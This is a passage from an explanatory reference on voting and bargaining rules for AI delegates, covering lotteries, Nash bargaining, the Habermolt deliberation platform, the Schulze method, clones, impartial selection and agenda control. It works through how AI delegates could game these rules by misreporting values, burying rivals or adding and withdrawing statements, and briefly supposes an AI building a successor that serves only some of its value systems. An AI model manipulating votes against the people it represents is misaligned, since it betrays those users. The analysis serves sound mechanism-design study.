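Animal Welfare could still get its way if the delegates were settling several decisions together and it gave up votes on the others. But on a single decision it has nothing to trade, so the strength of its objection to clams has little effect.

### What a real lottery costs

A designer could avoid the deception by actually holding the lottery, but would then have to accept some very unpopular results. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a case in which someone can save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man, George, in front of it. She has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. No compromise is available, so the lottery gives her a one in ten chance of pushing George. One of the three authors finds randomising plausible here, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

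Lotteries are most dangerous when a decision cannot be undone. In the Polymath discussion, a participant in two workshops on the parliamentary model raises the case of an AI system whose values come from several value systems that vote, and which is considering whether to build a more powerful successor that represents only some of them. Under majority rule, the value systems that would survive can outvote the rest, and the workshops found no voting method that reliably prevented this. Random dictatorship doesn't prevent it either, because the delegate whose ballot is drawn could choose a successor that serves only its own theory, and the others would have no chance in a later draw.

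Designers can't avoid these drawbacks by using chance sparingly. In *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, Barberà (1977) proves that rules that respect unanimity and limit the role of chance are either manipulable or dictatorial. Gibbard thought the sacrifices required by his own strategyproof lotteries were "exhorbitant" (his spelling).

When delegates are indifferent between some options, one ballot may not settle the outcome. A No Pork ballot, for example, doesn't decide whether Kira eats linguine or curry. The usual remedy is to keep drawing ballots until one decides between the remaining options, which would give Kira a 40% chance of the pie, 47.5% of linguine and 12.5% of curry. Voting sincerely is still a dominant strategy, but sometimes another lottery would be better for some delegates and worse for none. *The Impossibility of Extending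 Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no method of handling indifference keeps random dictatorship both strategyproof and efficient, even under a much weaker standard of strategyproofness.

### Lotteries that use more of the ballot

Random dictatorship ignores everything below first place. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, asks whether other strategyproof lotteries can come close to ordinary voting rules. To imitate Borda, the lottery draws one ballot, then picks an option with probability proportional to its Borda points on that ballot. Each option's overall chance is then proportional to its total Borda score. A voter does best to rank sincerely because this gives the highest chances to the options it likes most. To imitate Copeland's rule, the lottery draws two options and holds a majority vote between them.

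The earlier example with 21 voters shows how much these lotteries differ. C was the Condorcet winner, B won under Borda, 13 voters ranked A last, and all 21 ranked B above D:

| Lottery | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 38% | 33% | 29% | 0% |
| Borda lottery | 19% | 35% | 30% | 16% |
| Vote between two random options | 0% | 33% | 50% | 17% |

Random dictatorship is most likely to pick A, the option most voters like least. The vote between two random options never picks A and gives C a 50% chance. But this vote and the Borda lottery both sometimes pick D, even though every voter prefers B. Sonnenschein's corollary implies that any strategyproof lottery other than a mixture of dictatorships must sometimes pick an option when every voter prefers another.

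Procaccia measures success by the winner's average score as a share of the highest score. For Borda and Copeland, his lotteries guarantee slightly more than half, and no strategyproof lottery can guarantee much more when there are many options. This guarantee is weak because picking an option at random already achieves about half. For plurality, the best possible guarantee shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of options. For Minimax, no strategyproof lottery gives a worthwhile guarantee.

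Maximal lotteries use the head-to-head votes more fully. A lottery is maximal if no option would beat its random pick by a positive margin on average. When one option beats every other, as C does among the 21 voters, the maximal lottery always picks it. If there is a majority cycle instead, the lottery divides the probability among the options in the cycle.

Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's theorem implies no strategyproof lottery always elects the Condorcet winner. In the earlier Minimax example with five delegates, delegate 5 ranked B, A, C but could create a cycle by reporting B, C, A. Under a maximal lottery, this changes a certain win for A into a 60% chance of A and a 20% chance each of B and C. Delegate 5 benefits from the false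 ballot if it prefers B to A by more than it prefers A to C.

Maximal lotteries also do not favor C, the compromise between the two blocs. The delegates split fifty to fifty on every pair of options, so every lottery over A, B and C is maximal. Head-to-head votes do not record that both blocs value C at 0.9 rather than 0.1.

### Calculating the bargain

If delegates cannot trust one another to keep a deal, the designer can calculate the deal and enact it. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat a morally uncertain person's choice as a bargain between parts of the person that hold different theories. The standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the option or lottery with the highest product of the theories' gains over the disagreement point, which is what happens without a deal. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of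 Moral Uncertainty*, uses as the disagreement point a lottery that gives each theory's favourite option a chance equal to the credence in that theory. She also weights the gains by credence.

The disagreement point is worth 0.5 to each of the two blocs. C gives each a gain of 0.4, and no lottery gives a higher product of their gains, so the program chooses C. Nobody casts a vote, so nobody can break the deal at the last moment. A theory also can't gain influence by multiplying all its values by ten, because this multiplies every product by ten.

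Kaczmarek and colleagues use a similar formula in a case where rising water threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. One theory counts the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. With equal credence in the two theories, a coin toss between the shafts has an expected value of 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second. Blocking neither has a value of 18 under the first and 9 under the second, so the bargain is to block neither.

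When only two options exist and the theories disagree, there is nothing to bargain over. Greaves gives the example of a person who has 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. Under the formula, she eats meat with a probability of 90%, however serious the possible wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a version without randomness, in which she does whatever the lottery would most probably select. But their representatives still bargain as if the lottery were real, so actual AI delegates could work out that it isn't as easily as they could in Newberry and Ord's version.

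The result can also depend on which choices the program considers together. Greaves describes a person with equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to the local needy or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The donation matters more under utilitarianism, and the killing matters more under common-sense morality. If she decides both together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 under each theory. If she decides them separately, each becomes an even lottery, worth 0 on average under each theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest combining all the choices a person can make at once. The formula also doesn't determine a choice when one theory values all options equally, because that theory's gain is always zero and so is the product. Greaves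 lists this as an open problem.

The calculation depends on how much each theory values the options, so delegates that report these values themselves can gain by lying. Suppose bloc 1 reports that C is worth only 0.5 to it instead of 0.9. The lottery with the highest product now picks C with probability 7/9 and A with probability 2/9. By its true values, bloc 1 gets 0.92, up from 0.9, while bloc 2 falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Bloc 1 misreported only the value of C, leaving its ranking and the values at both ends of its scale unchanged. Bloc 2 could detect the lie only if it knew independently how much bloc 1's theory values a compromise.

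## Habermolt: delegates that write the options and rank them

Most of the examples so far gave delegates a fixed list of options, although delegates in a moral parliament may propose compromises. On Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for people, the delegates write the options themselves and then rank them. By May 2026, when its developers published *Habermolt*, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, in which 159 agents wrote 2,404 opinions.

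### From an interview to a winning statement

An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's values, which it carries into every deliberation. At intervals that the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those on which it thinks it can speak for the user. There it does up to three things:

1. It writes a short opinion on the user's behalf.
2. It reads everyone's opinions and, if it finds that an important position is missing, adds a candidate statement, which is a text meant as a shared position for the whole group.
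3. It ranks all the candidate statements, including any that it wrote.

The Schulze method then picks one statement from the rankings. The process has no rounds, so agents can join at any time, users can edit anything their agents have submitted, and the platform recomputes the winner after each change.

The Habermas Machine, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, uses a central language model to write the statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. People write down their opinions, and the central model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the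 predicted rankings. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adds that each simulated election has 16 drafts, and that the participants themselves then rank the winners of four such elections. Afterwards they criticise the winning statement and the machine revises it.

The second model is also an AI delegate, since it casts ballots for people. Like the evaluators in the Automated Moral Parliament, it is trained only to match human judgements, which gives it no incentive to misreport. A participant can steer the machine only through their opinion, criticism or final ranking. Criticism may be the most effective of these, because Tessler and colleagues report that the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

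### The Schulze method step by step

Markus Schulze proposed the method in 1997, and more than 200 organisations now use it, including the software project Debian. The definition that Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, gives starts from head-to-head votes. Suppose eleven agents rank three statements:

| Agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | B, A, C |
| 3 | A, C, B |
| 3 | C, B, A |
| 1 | A, B, C |

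B beats A by 7 to 4, A beats C by 8 to 3, and C beats B by 6 to 5. This is a majority cycle, which the method resolves in three steps:

1. Draw an arrow from the winner of each head-to-head vote to the loser, and label it with the winner's votes. Here the arrows are B→A (7), A→C (8) and C→B (6).
2. For each pair of statements, find the strongest chain of arrows in each direction. A chain is as strong as its weakest arrow.
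3. Place one statement above another if its chain to the other is stronger than the chain back. A statement wins if no other is above it.

| Pair | Strongest chains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B→A: 7; A→C→B: 6 | B above A |
| B and C | B→A→C: 7; C→B: 6 | B above C |
| A and C | A→C: 8; C→B→A: 6 | A above C |

B wins, which in effect overrules the narrowest of the three majorities, the one for C over B. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins, because no arrow points to it and so nothing can be placed above it.

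### Ranking a strong rival last

The agent that ranks A, B, C gets its second choice. Suppose it moves B to last place and reports A, C, B. B still beats A by 7 to 4 and A still beats C by 8 to 3, but C now beats B by 7 to 4:

| Pair | Strongest chains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B→A: 7; A→C→B: 7 | Tie |
| B and C | B→A→C: 7; C→B: 7 | Tie |
| A and C | A→C: 8; C→B→A: 7 | A above C |

C is now the only statement ranked below another, so A and B tie for first place. If ties go to the earlier letter, the agent gets its favourite, A. If a lottery breaks the tie, A has an even chance of winning. The agent prefers either of these to getting B for certain.

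Voting theorists call this burying, and it can backfire. If the four agents that rank B, A, C bury A in return, C beats both A and B by 7 to 4 and wins, although eight of the eleven agents prefer A to C.

Holliday and colleagues found Minimax one of the hardest rules for their neural networks to exploit. They did not test the Schulze method, but Schulze cites random simulations in which it agreed with Minimax almost 99% of the time, so a lone manipulator with partial information would probably find the Schulze method hard to exploit too.

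Habermolt makes manipulation easier than that in one respect. The platform shows how the agents' rankings are distributed, lets users change their agent's ranking at any time and immediately recomputes the winner. A user could therefore try different rankings and keep the one that gave the best result, without having to predict their effects.

In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a July 2026 post from the Cooperative AI Foundation, the platform's two founders concede that their way of combining views "can be gamed". They mention users who send in several agents or push their agent towards a more extreme position. An extreme position has no extra weight in a ranking, though it would in an average. But agents read all the opinions before they look for common ground, so an exaggerated opinion could shift the statements that other agents write.

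### What authorship adds

An agent that can write statements can change the winner without casting a false ballot. Suppose the eleven agents start with only B and C, and C wins by 6 to 5. One of the agents that rank B first then writes A, and everybody ranks the three statements sincerely, as in the first table. A loses to B by 7 to 4 but beats C by 8 to 3, which completes a cycle. C's victory over B is the narrowest in the cycle, so it no longer counts and B wins. Examining the ballots would reveal nothing wrong, because every agent ranked the statements sincerely.

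An author can also gain by withdrawing a statement. Suppose A's author is instead one of the three agents that rank A, C, B. While A is in the pool, B wins, which is the author's last choice. If the author deletes A, its second choice, C, wins.

Economists call this strategic candidacy. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton introduced the problem in 2001, with human candidates who each prefer themselves to all others. They asked which voting procedures never give a candidate a reason to withdraw when everybody else is running. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) summarises their answer. If no candidate can vote, only dictatorial procedures qualify. If some candidates can vote, some non-dictatorial procedures that respect unanimity qualify too. Habermolt's delegates vote as well as write the options, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them, but the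 withdrawal of A shows that the Schulze method can still reward withdrawing.

An agent writing a statement must also decide how far to compromise. If it has read all the opinions, it can write a statement as close to its own user's view as a majority will accept. The proposers in Ali's bargaining games had a similar opportunity and mostly misjudged what the others would accept, but better models might not.

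### Near-copies of a statement

Similar candidates can spoil each other's chances. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes. Peter Zimmerman, a Republican who ran as an independent after losing his party's primary, got 95,519, and the official Republican candidate, Joe Dunne, got 86,923. Berker and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are even easier to introduce when the candidates are drafts of a text.

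Nicolaus Tideman gave the standard definition in 1987. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other option wins.

The Borda count fails this test, as the five-delegate example near the start of this reference shows. All five delegates ranked C directly below B, so B and C were clones. A would have beaten B by three votes to two, but adding C let B win by 7 points to 6. Plurality and Minimax also fail, while instant runoff, Split Cycle and the Schulze method pass. Ranked Pairs, which accepts head-to-head victories from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle, also passes with suitable tie-breaking.

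Passing the test gives little protection against near-clones. Suppose statement A in the eleven-agent example is a reworded version of B. Eight agents rank A and B next to each other, but three place C between them, so A and B are not clones by Tideman's definition. Adding A changes the winner from C to B, as before. Chooi and colleagues call clone independence "brittle" for this reason and cite an election in which near-clones change the result under the Schulze method.

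Even with exact clones, the rule may choose badly among them. Berker and colleagues give an example with 15 voters in which the Schulze method produces a tie between two clones, although eight of the voters prefer one to the other.

Protection against clones affects what people do only if they believe in it. A user who doesn't trust the method might hold back a good statement for fear of splitting support for a similar one. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that instant runoff and Ranked Pairs are immune to clones in a sense that is easy to verify as the count proceeds in rounds, and that the Schulze method is not immune in this sense.

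Chooi and colleagues also question whether clone independence is desirable. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements that voters consider interchangeable and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, a clone-independent rule that follows the majority elects it, because the 99 neutral statements count as one.

They recommend the proportional veto core, a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets 30% of the voters block a statement if they all prefer the same 70% of the pool to it, and larger groups need a smaller share of the pool. A 40% minority that prefers 99% of the statements to the insult could therefore block it. In simulations with ChatGPT-generated preferences, the Schulze method and plurality sometimes picked statements that substantial groups could have blocked.

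This veto suits the Habermas Machine better than Habermolt. A group's power to block a statement depends on how much of the pool the group prefers to that statement, so agents that write their own statements could gain power by adding copies of the ones they like.

### Statements that absent agents have not ranked

The Schulze method, as Habermolt applies it, needs a complete ranking from every agent. When a new statement arrives, the platform inserts it at the median position in each earlier participant's ranking, and the agent can move it later. The developers describe the median as an unbiased starting position.

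The paper reports no attempt to exploit this rule, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose ten absent agents have ranked A, B, C and D. Five rank A and B as their top two, and the other five rank C and D as theirs. An eleventh agent now writes a statement E and ranks it first. The platform places E third on the other ten ballots, between each agent's top two statements and its bottom two.

E beats A by 6 to 5, with support from its author and the five agents that put A in the bottom half. It beats B, C and D by the same count, so it is the Condorcet winner and becomes the group's statement. The other ten agents have not considered E, and all of them might have ranked it last if they had.

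The author can do this because the group is evenly divided. If a statement beats all the existing ones, and more than half of all the agents rank it in the upper half of their lists, it also beats the new statement and stays in first place. The rule is therefore easiest to exploit in polarised deliberations.

The advantage would disappear once the other agents ranked E themselves, but they may not get the chance, because the creator of a deliberation can close it at any time, including right after adding a statement. The developers also report exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which they take as a sign that agents rarely revise. The platform may just be storing each agent's latest ranking, but if agents do not revise, a median placement could be permanent.

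Because the voters are software, the platform could ask all of them to rank a new statement before recounting the votes. This would use computing power but none of the users' time. Putting unread statements last would also stop the trick, but then a good late statement could not win until enough agents had considered it.

### What the platform's records show

Agents that speak for different people write surprisingly similar opinions. The developers compared opinions within the same deliberation using cosine similarity, which is higher when texts are more alike. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic, although there were only 33 of the latter. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, averaged 0.747. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions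 written from memory began with the same words.

The developers suspect that a model's own default view is replacing what the agent knows about its user. If the statements agents write are as similar as their opinions, near-copies will be common even when nobody is trying to manipulate the vote. Users also rarely correct their agents. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one.

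The developers also worried that agents might write statements to win instead of to represent their users. To see whether this arrangement made the results worse, they compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. For each agent, a judge model decided whether a method's statement or a baseline statement represented the agent's user better. The judge also rated from 1 to 5 how readily a policymaker could act on the statement. Two models served as judges, and the table gives GPT-5.4-mini's score first and Claude Haiku 4.5's second:

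| Method | Preferred to the baseline | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze method | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry model | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model writes, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model writes (baseline) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model writes 15 statements, agents rank them | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |

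(The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of each statement from its wins and losses against the others.)

Habermolt's method ranked first for representativeness and the specific prompt ranked first for actionability, so the developers conclude that the two goals conflict. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because only the GPT judge's scores support their claim that agents do not recognise the specific prompt's statement as their own. The Claude judge gave that statement 0.87, almost as high as the 0.93 it gave Habermolt's.

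The developers also see no sign that letting agents write the statements makes the results worse. But the platform's statements accumulated over weeks, while the competing methods produced theirs in a single round. That difference could hide any harm from agents that write statements to win.

The paper does not directly measure whether agents favour their own statements. The ranking prompt instructs an agent to judge statements by its user's values and to rank vague ones low, without mentioning who wrote them. An agent may still recognise its own text, and people who run their own agents can instruct them however they like. An agent that ranks its own statement high may still be sincere, because it wrote the statement with its user's views in mind. A better test would compare the rank an agent gives its own statement with the rank that agents with similar opinions give it.

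### Keeping authors out of their own contests

If authors do favour their own statements, the platform could stop counting their ballots in any contest that includes a statement they wrote. Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin, and independently Noga Alon and colleagues, studied a similar problem in which a group elects one of its members. A selection procedure is impartial if no member's vote affects that member's own chance of winning. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) gives an early example of a procedure that was not impartial. Citizens of ancient Athens voted on whom to expel from the city, and someone who feared expulsion could reduce that risk by voting for another likely victim.

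Alon and colleagues' mechanism assigns each member to one of two groups by coin toss. Only votes from the first group count, and the member of the second group who receives the most of them wins.

On average, the winner has at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular member. If the most popular member has 12 votes, for example, the winner has at least 3 on average. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) explains why. The most popular member lands in the second group half the time, and each of its supporters lands in the first group half the time. The mechanism therefore counts a quarter of the most popular member's votes on average, and the winner must have at least that many.

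Bousquet, Norin and Vetta (2014), in *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection*, describe a mechanism that raises the guarantee from a quarter to a half. They also prove that an impartial mechanism can get arbitrarily close to the full number of votes if the most popular member has enough of them.

All these mechanisms rely on chance, and *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) shows why they need it. Suppose two members vote for each other and a procedure without chance selects the first. If the second withdraws its vote, impartiality means the second still cannot win. The first then wins with no votes, although the second has one. So a procedure without chance cannot give a guarantee above zero in the worst case.

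Habermolt could use the mechanism by splitting its agents at random into two groups, counting only the first group's rankings and letting only the second group's statements compete. This would discard about half the statements and half the rankings. If the best statement had a single author, it would be excluded half the time.

This would remove an agent's influence over its own statement, but the research assumes that members care only about whether they themselves win. Habermolt's agents also care which of the other statements wins. With three or more statements, an agent in the first group could still rank a strong statement insincerely low to help one it prefers. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to the first group's vote.

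The platform would therefore need a strategyproof rule as well. For example, it could use random dictatorship but skip any statement that the drawn agent wrote. Ranking the other statements sincerely would then be a dominant strategy. An agent also could not lose by submitting a statement that it preferred to all the others, since this would only give that statement some chance of winning. However, the agent would still have to guess what others liked when deciding what to write. The rule could also adopt a statement that only one agent likes, even though the platform is meant to find consensus.

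Any such scheme depends on knowing who wrote each statement. A user with two agents could have one write a statement and the other vote for it. Agents that write alike create the same problem by accident, because an agent that cannot vote for its own statement can vote for a near-copy. The platform would have to limit each user to one agent and decide when two statements are so similar that the author of one should not vote on the other.

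## Delegates that vote bill by bill

A delegate voting on a single bill can only vote yes or no. It can't add an option to change the winner, as an agent on Habermolt can by adding a statement to the list. With just two options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. Two proposals from 2025 would have AI delegates vote this way, one on behalf of citizens and the other on behalf of shareholders.

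### An agent for every citizen or shareholder

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes a return to direct democracy in which each citizen's AI agent votes on every bill. Developers would train the agent to reflect its owner's opinions, ethical intuitions and views on public spending. The owner would decide how much freedom to give it and could step in on particular matters. Lavi doesn't specify a voting rule, who would write the bills, or in what order the agents would vote on them. She does want separate procedures for different kinds of legislation, so that a constitution stays hard to change. She accepts the label "speculative" because those with the power to set up such a system would have to give that power up.

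Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, address a narrower problem. Many people own shares through mutual funds, and the funds' managers vote at company meetings for them. Some funds let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of those eligible joined Vanguard's pilot. In the proposed system, a language model learns about each investor from background information and stated views. The fund then decides how to vote on a company proposal in four steps:

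1. The model estimates the probability that each investor would support the proposal.
2. The fund can round each probability to a yes or a no, or leave it as it is.
3. It weights the results by each investor's share of the fund and adds them up.
4. It either splits its votes in the same proportions or casts them all with the majority.

The choice in step 2 can change the result. Suppose two investors each own 40% of a fund and are each 55% likely to support a proposal, while a third owns 20% and is 10% likely to. Support is 80% with rounding and 46% without it. Rounding also removes a reason to exaggerate. Without it, an investor who mildly favours a proposal can raise the total by telling the model she passionately supports it, much as a delegate gains by exaggerating under score voting.

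The choice in step 4 can matter just as much. Suppose the fund owns 40% of a company, investors holding 55% of the fund support a proposal, and so do the holders of 45% of the company's other shares. If the fund splits its votes, the proposal gets 22% + 27% = 49% and fails. If the fund votes as a block, it gets 40% + 27% = 67% and passes.

### May's theorem

In 1952 Kenneth May identified what is special about majority voting between two options. Suppose each voter can vote for A, vote for B or abstain, and the result is A, B or a tie. As Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, summarises the theorem, majority voting is the only rule that meets three conditions:

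- Anonymity: it makes no difference who casts which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats the two options alike, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if A is winning or tied and one voter moves towards A, then A wins.

Anonymity means that only the number of votes for each option matters. If the numbers are equal, the result must be a tie, because switching every vote would leave the numbers the same but, by neutrality, turn a win for A into a win for B. If one abstainer then votes for A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and further votes for A keep it the winner. The same holds for B by neutrality.

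Strategyproofness requires less than this. A rule is strategyproof if moving a vote towards an option never makes that option do worse. A two-thirds requirement for changing the constitution breaks neutrality, because it favours the existing law, and weighting votes by stake breaks anonymity. In an isolated yes-or-no vote, sincere voting is still a dominant strategy under both rules, and also when a fund votes as a block.

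### When one vote affects the next

Votes on legislation are often linked. Suppose A is a bill, B is an amended version of it and C is the existing law. Delegate 1 ranks them A, B, C; delegate 2 ranks them B, C, A; and delegate 3 ranks them C, A, B, which creates a majority cycle. They first vote on whether to keep A or replace it with B, and the winner is then put to a vote against C. Sincere voting elects C, but delegate 1 can get B, which it prefers to C, by voting for the amendment even though it prefers the original bill.

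Robin Farquharson worked out in the 1960s how voters behave if everyone looks ahead like this. His reasoning starts with the final vote, where only two options remain and sincere voting is best. In that vote C would beat A, but B would beat C, so the first vote is in effect a choice between C and B. Delegates 1 and 2 prefer B, so they vote for the amendment, and it becomes law.

*Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* applies the same method to votes on a series of separate issues. It explicitly assumes that the voters know the order of the votes and each other's preferences, that they are all perfectly rational, and that they all know this. AI delegates might come closer to these assumptions than human legislators do, but a group that mixes strong and weak models would not.

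That difference matters even when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose the votes come in the same order, but the delegates now have these rankings:

| Delegate | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, A, B |
| 2 | A, C, B |
| 3 | B, A, C |

A beats both B and C by two votes to one, so A wins if every delegate votes sincerely. But suppose delegate 1 alone looks ahead and votes for B in the first round, although it ranks B last. Delegate 3 also votes for B, so B beats A and then loses to C, delegate 1's favourite.

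Delegate 3 could have prevented this by looking ahead too, since the danger comes from one delegate looking further ahead than the others. It would have seen that B could not win the second vote and that helping B would lead to C, its last choice. It would then have voted for A, which would have won both rounds. Osborne gives the general result that a Condorcet winner, if one exists, wins any such series of two-way votes when everyone looks ahead.

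### The power to set the agenda

With the majority cycle, whoever chooses the order of the votes can choose the winner:

| Order of votes | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, then C | C | B |
| B against C, then A | A | C |
| A against C, then B | B | A |

The chair still has this power when delegates look ahead, but needs a different order. A chair who wants C and wrongly expects sincere votes will choose the first order and get B.

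When there are more options, the chair can do much more damage. Suppose three delegates each want as much money as possible for their own district, and the current plan gives each district 33 million. The chair proposes one new plan after another, and each delegate votes sincerely between the current plan and the new one:

| Plan | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Delegates in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
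| Current plan | 33 | 33 | 33 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 49 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 0 | 50 | 49 | 2 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 1 | 0 | 50 | 1 and 3 |
| Fourth proposal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, yet all three districts end up with far less than they had at the start.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that such paths are common. When options differ along several dimensions, as budgets do, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. A chair can therefore set an agenda that ends at almost any option, even one that everyone likes less than some alternative. The theorem assumes that preferences vary smoothly across options and that no two voters have the same preferences over any small region of options.

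Delegates that know the whole agenda and look ahead can avoid the worst of this. In the budget example, they would see that accepting the third proposal leads to the fourth. Each of the three plans before the third proposal would beat the fourth in the last vote, so the delegates reject the third. The second proposal beats both plans before it, so it wins. District 1 still gets nothing, but the money isn't wasted. If the chair reveals the proposals one at a time, the delegates cannot reason backwards from the last vote.

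Feld, Grofman and Miller are less pessimistic in *Limits on Agenda Control*. They find that votes move policy much more easily towards the centre of the voters' positions than away from it, so plausible agendas probably end near the middle. This may be less reassuring for AI delegates, because Lavi's agents could get through fifty votes in minutes, while a human assembly would lose patience with a chair who called that many to move a policy gradually outwards. Her design would therefore need rules on who may propose bills and when voting on a subject stops. Drawing the order of the votes by lot would prevent the chair from choosing it, though delegates could still gain by voting with later votes in mind.

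### Voting on many bills at once

Suppose delegates vote yes or no on each of ten bills at the same time. The votes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combined outcomes, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies if delegates may rank those outcomes in any way. But many preferences over bills are simpler. A delegate's preferences are separable if adding a bill it likes on its own to any set of other bills always makes the outcome better for it, and adding a bill it dislikes on its own always makes the outcome worse. With two bills, 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the four outcomes are separable.

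*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) identifies every strategyproof rule for separable preferences under which any set of bills can pass. Under each such rule, every bill has its own list of winning coalitions, the groups of delegates whose support is enough to pass it. A winning coalition must still win if more delegates join it. Majority voting on each bill is one such rule. Another might require two thirds for constitutional changes and let the delegates of one region decide bills about that region.

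These rules are strategyproof because a delegate with separable preferences doesn't need to know which other bills will pass. It either wants a bill or it doesn't, and voting for a bill never hurts the bill's chances. This is the strongest guarantee so far for delegates that decide many things, since it uses neither chance nor payments. It depends entirely on separability, however, and many bills interact. Suppose one bill funds a hospital and another funds a railway. Two of three delegates think that the country can afford only one of them:

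| Delegate | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital only | Railway only | Neither | Both |
| 2 | Railway only | Hospital only | Neither | Both |
| 3 | Both | Hospital only | Railway only | Neither |

Delegate 1 prefers the railway to nothing but doesn't want it in addition to the hospital, so its preferences are not separable. The same is true of delegate 2 with the two bills swapped. If each delegate votes for the bills in its best outcome, both bills pass by two votes to one, which is the worst result for delegates 1 and 2. Delegate 1 could get a better result by voting against the hospital, so that only the railway passes. Delegate 2 could also do better by voting against the railway, so that only the hospital passes. If they both switch their votes, neither bill passes.

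Announcing the result on the hospital before the vote on the railway would help here, because delegates 1 and 2 reject the railway once the hospital has passed. But announcing results lets one vote affect the next, so the order can matter again. If the railway comes first and each delegate starts by supporting the bills in its best outcome, the railway passes and the hospital fails.

Shareholder proposals can interact in the same way. An investor with shares in two oil companies might want each to cut production only if the other does too. In the design by Fulay and colleagues, the model predicts the investor's vote from her preferences and the text of one proposal, so it cannot account for what happens at the other company.

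### Trading votes

Even when preferences are separable, voting on bills one by one can leave everyone worse off than they need to be. Suppose three delegates each propose a bill worth 5 to themselves and −2 to each of the others. Every bill fails by two votes to one, and each delegate gets 0. If all three bills passed, each delegate would get 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. They could pass all three by trading votes, with each delegate also supporting one other delegate's bill.

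A participant in an online discussion of the moral parliament suggested studying such deals with a model in which 100 members vote on 10 bills in a fixed order, and a bill passes if a majority supports it. Each member scores every bill by how good or bad its passing would be, and all members know each other's scores. They may negotiate before the voting starts. Because each member adds up its scores, its preferences are separable, and without negotiation it has no reason to vote insincerely on any bill.

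Voting by committees doesn't prevent deals, because it is strategyproof but not group-strategyproof. A rule is group-strategyproof if no set of voters can change their ballots together so that all of them gain. In the model with 100 members, software could quickly check all 445,500 ways for two members to swap one vote each on different bills. One vote rarely decides a bill among 100 members, so most swaps would change nothing, and profitable deals would usually involve blocs.

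Deals can also hurt the members who are not part of them. As *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017) recounts, William Riker and Steven Brams gave examples in 1973 in which every trade benefits the two members who make it, yet the committee ends up with an outcome that is worse for everyone. A simplified version has three members and six bills, all of which would fail by two votes to one. Each pair of members can pass two of the bills by trading. Each member of the pair gains 3 from the bill it wants and loses 1 from the bill it agrees to support, while the third member loses 3 from each bill:

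| Trade | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | +2 | +2 | −6 |
| Members 1 and 3 | +2 | −6 | +2 |
| Members 2 and 3 | −6 | +2 | +2 |
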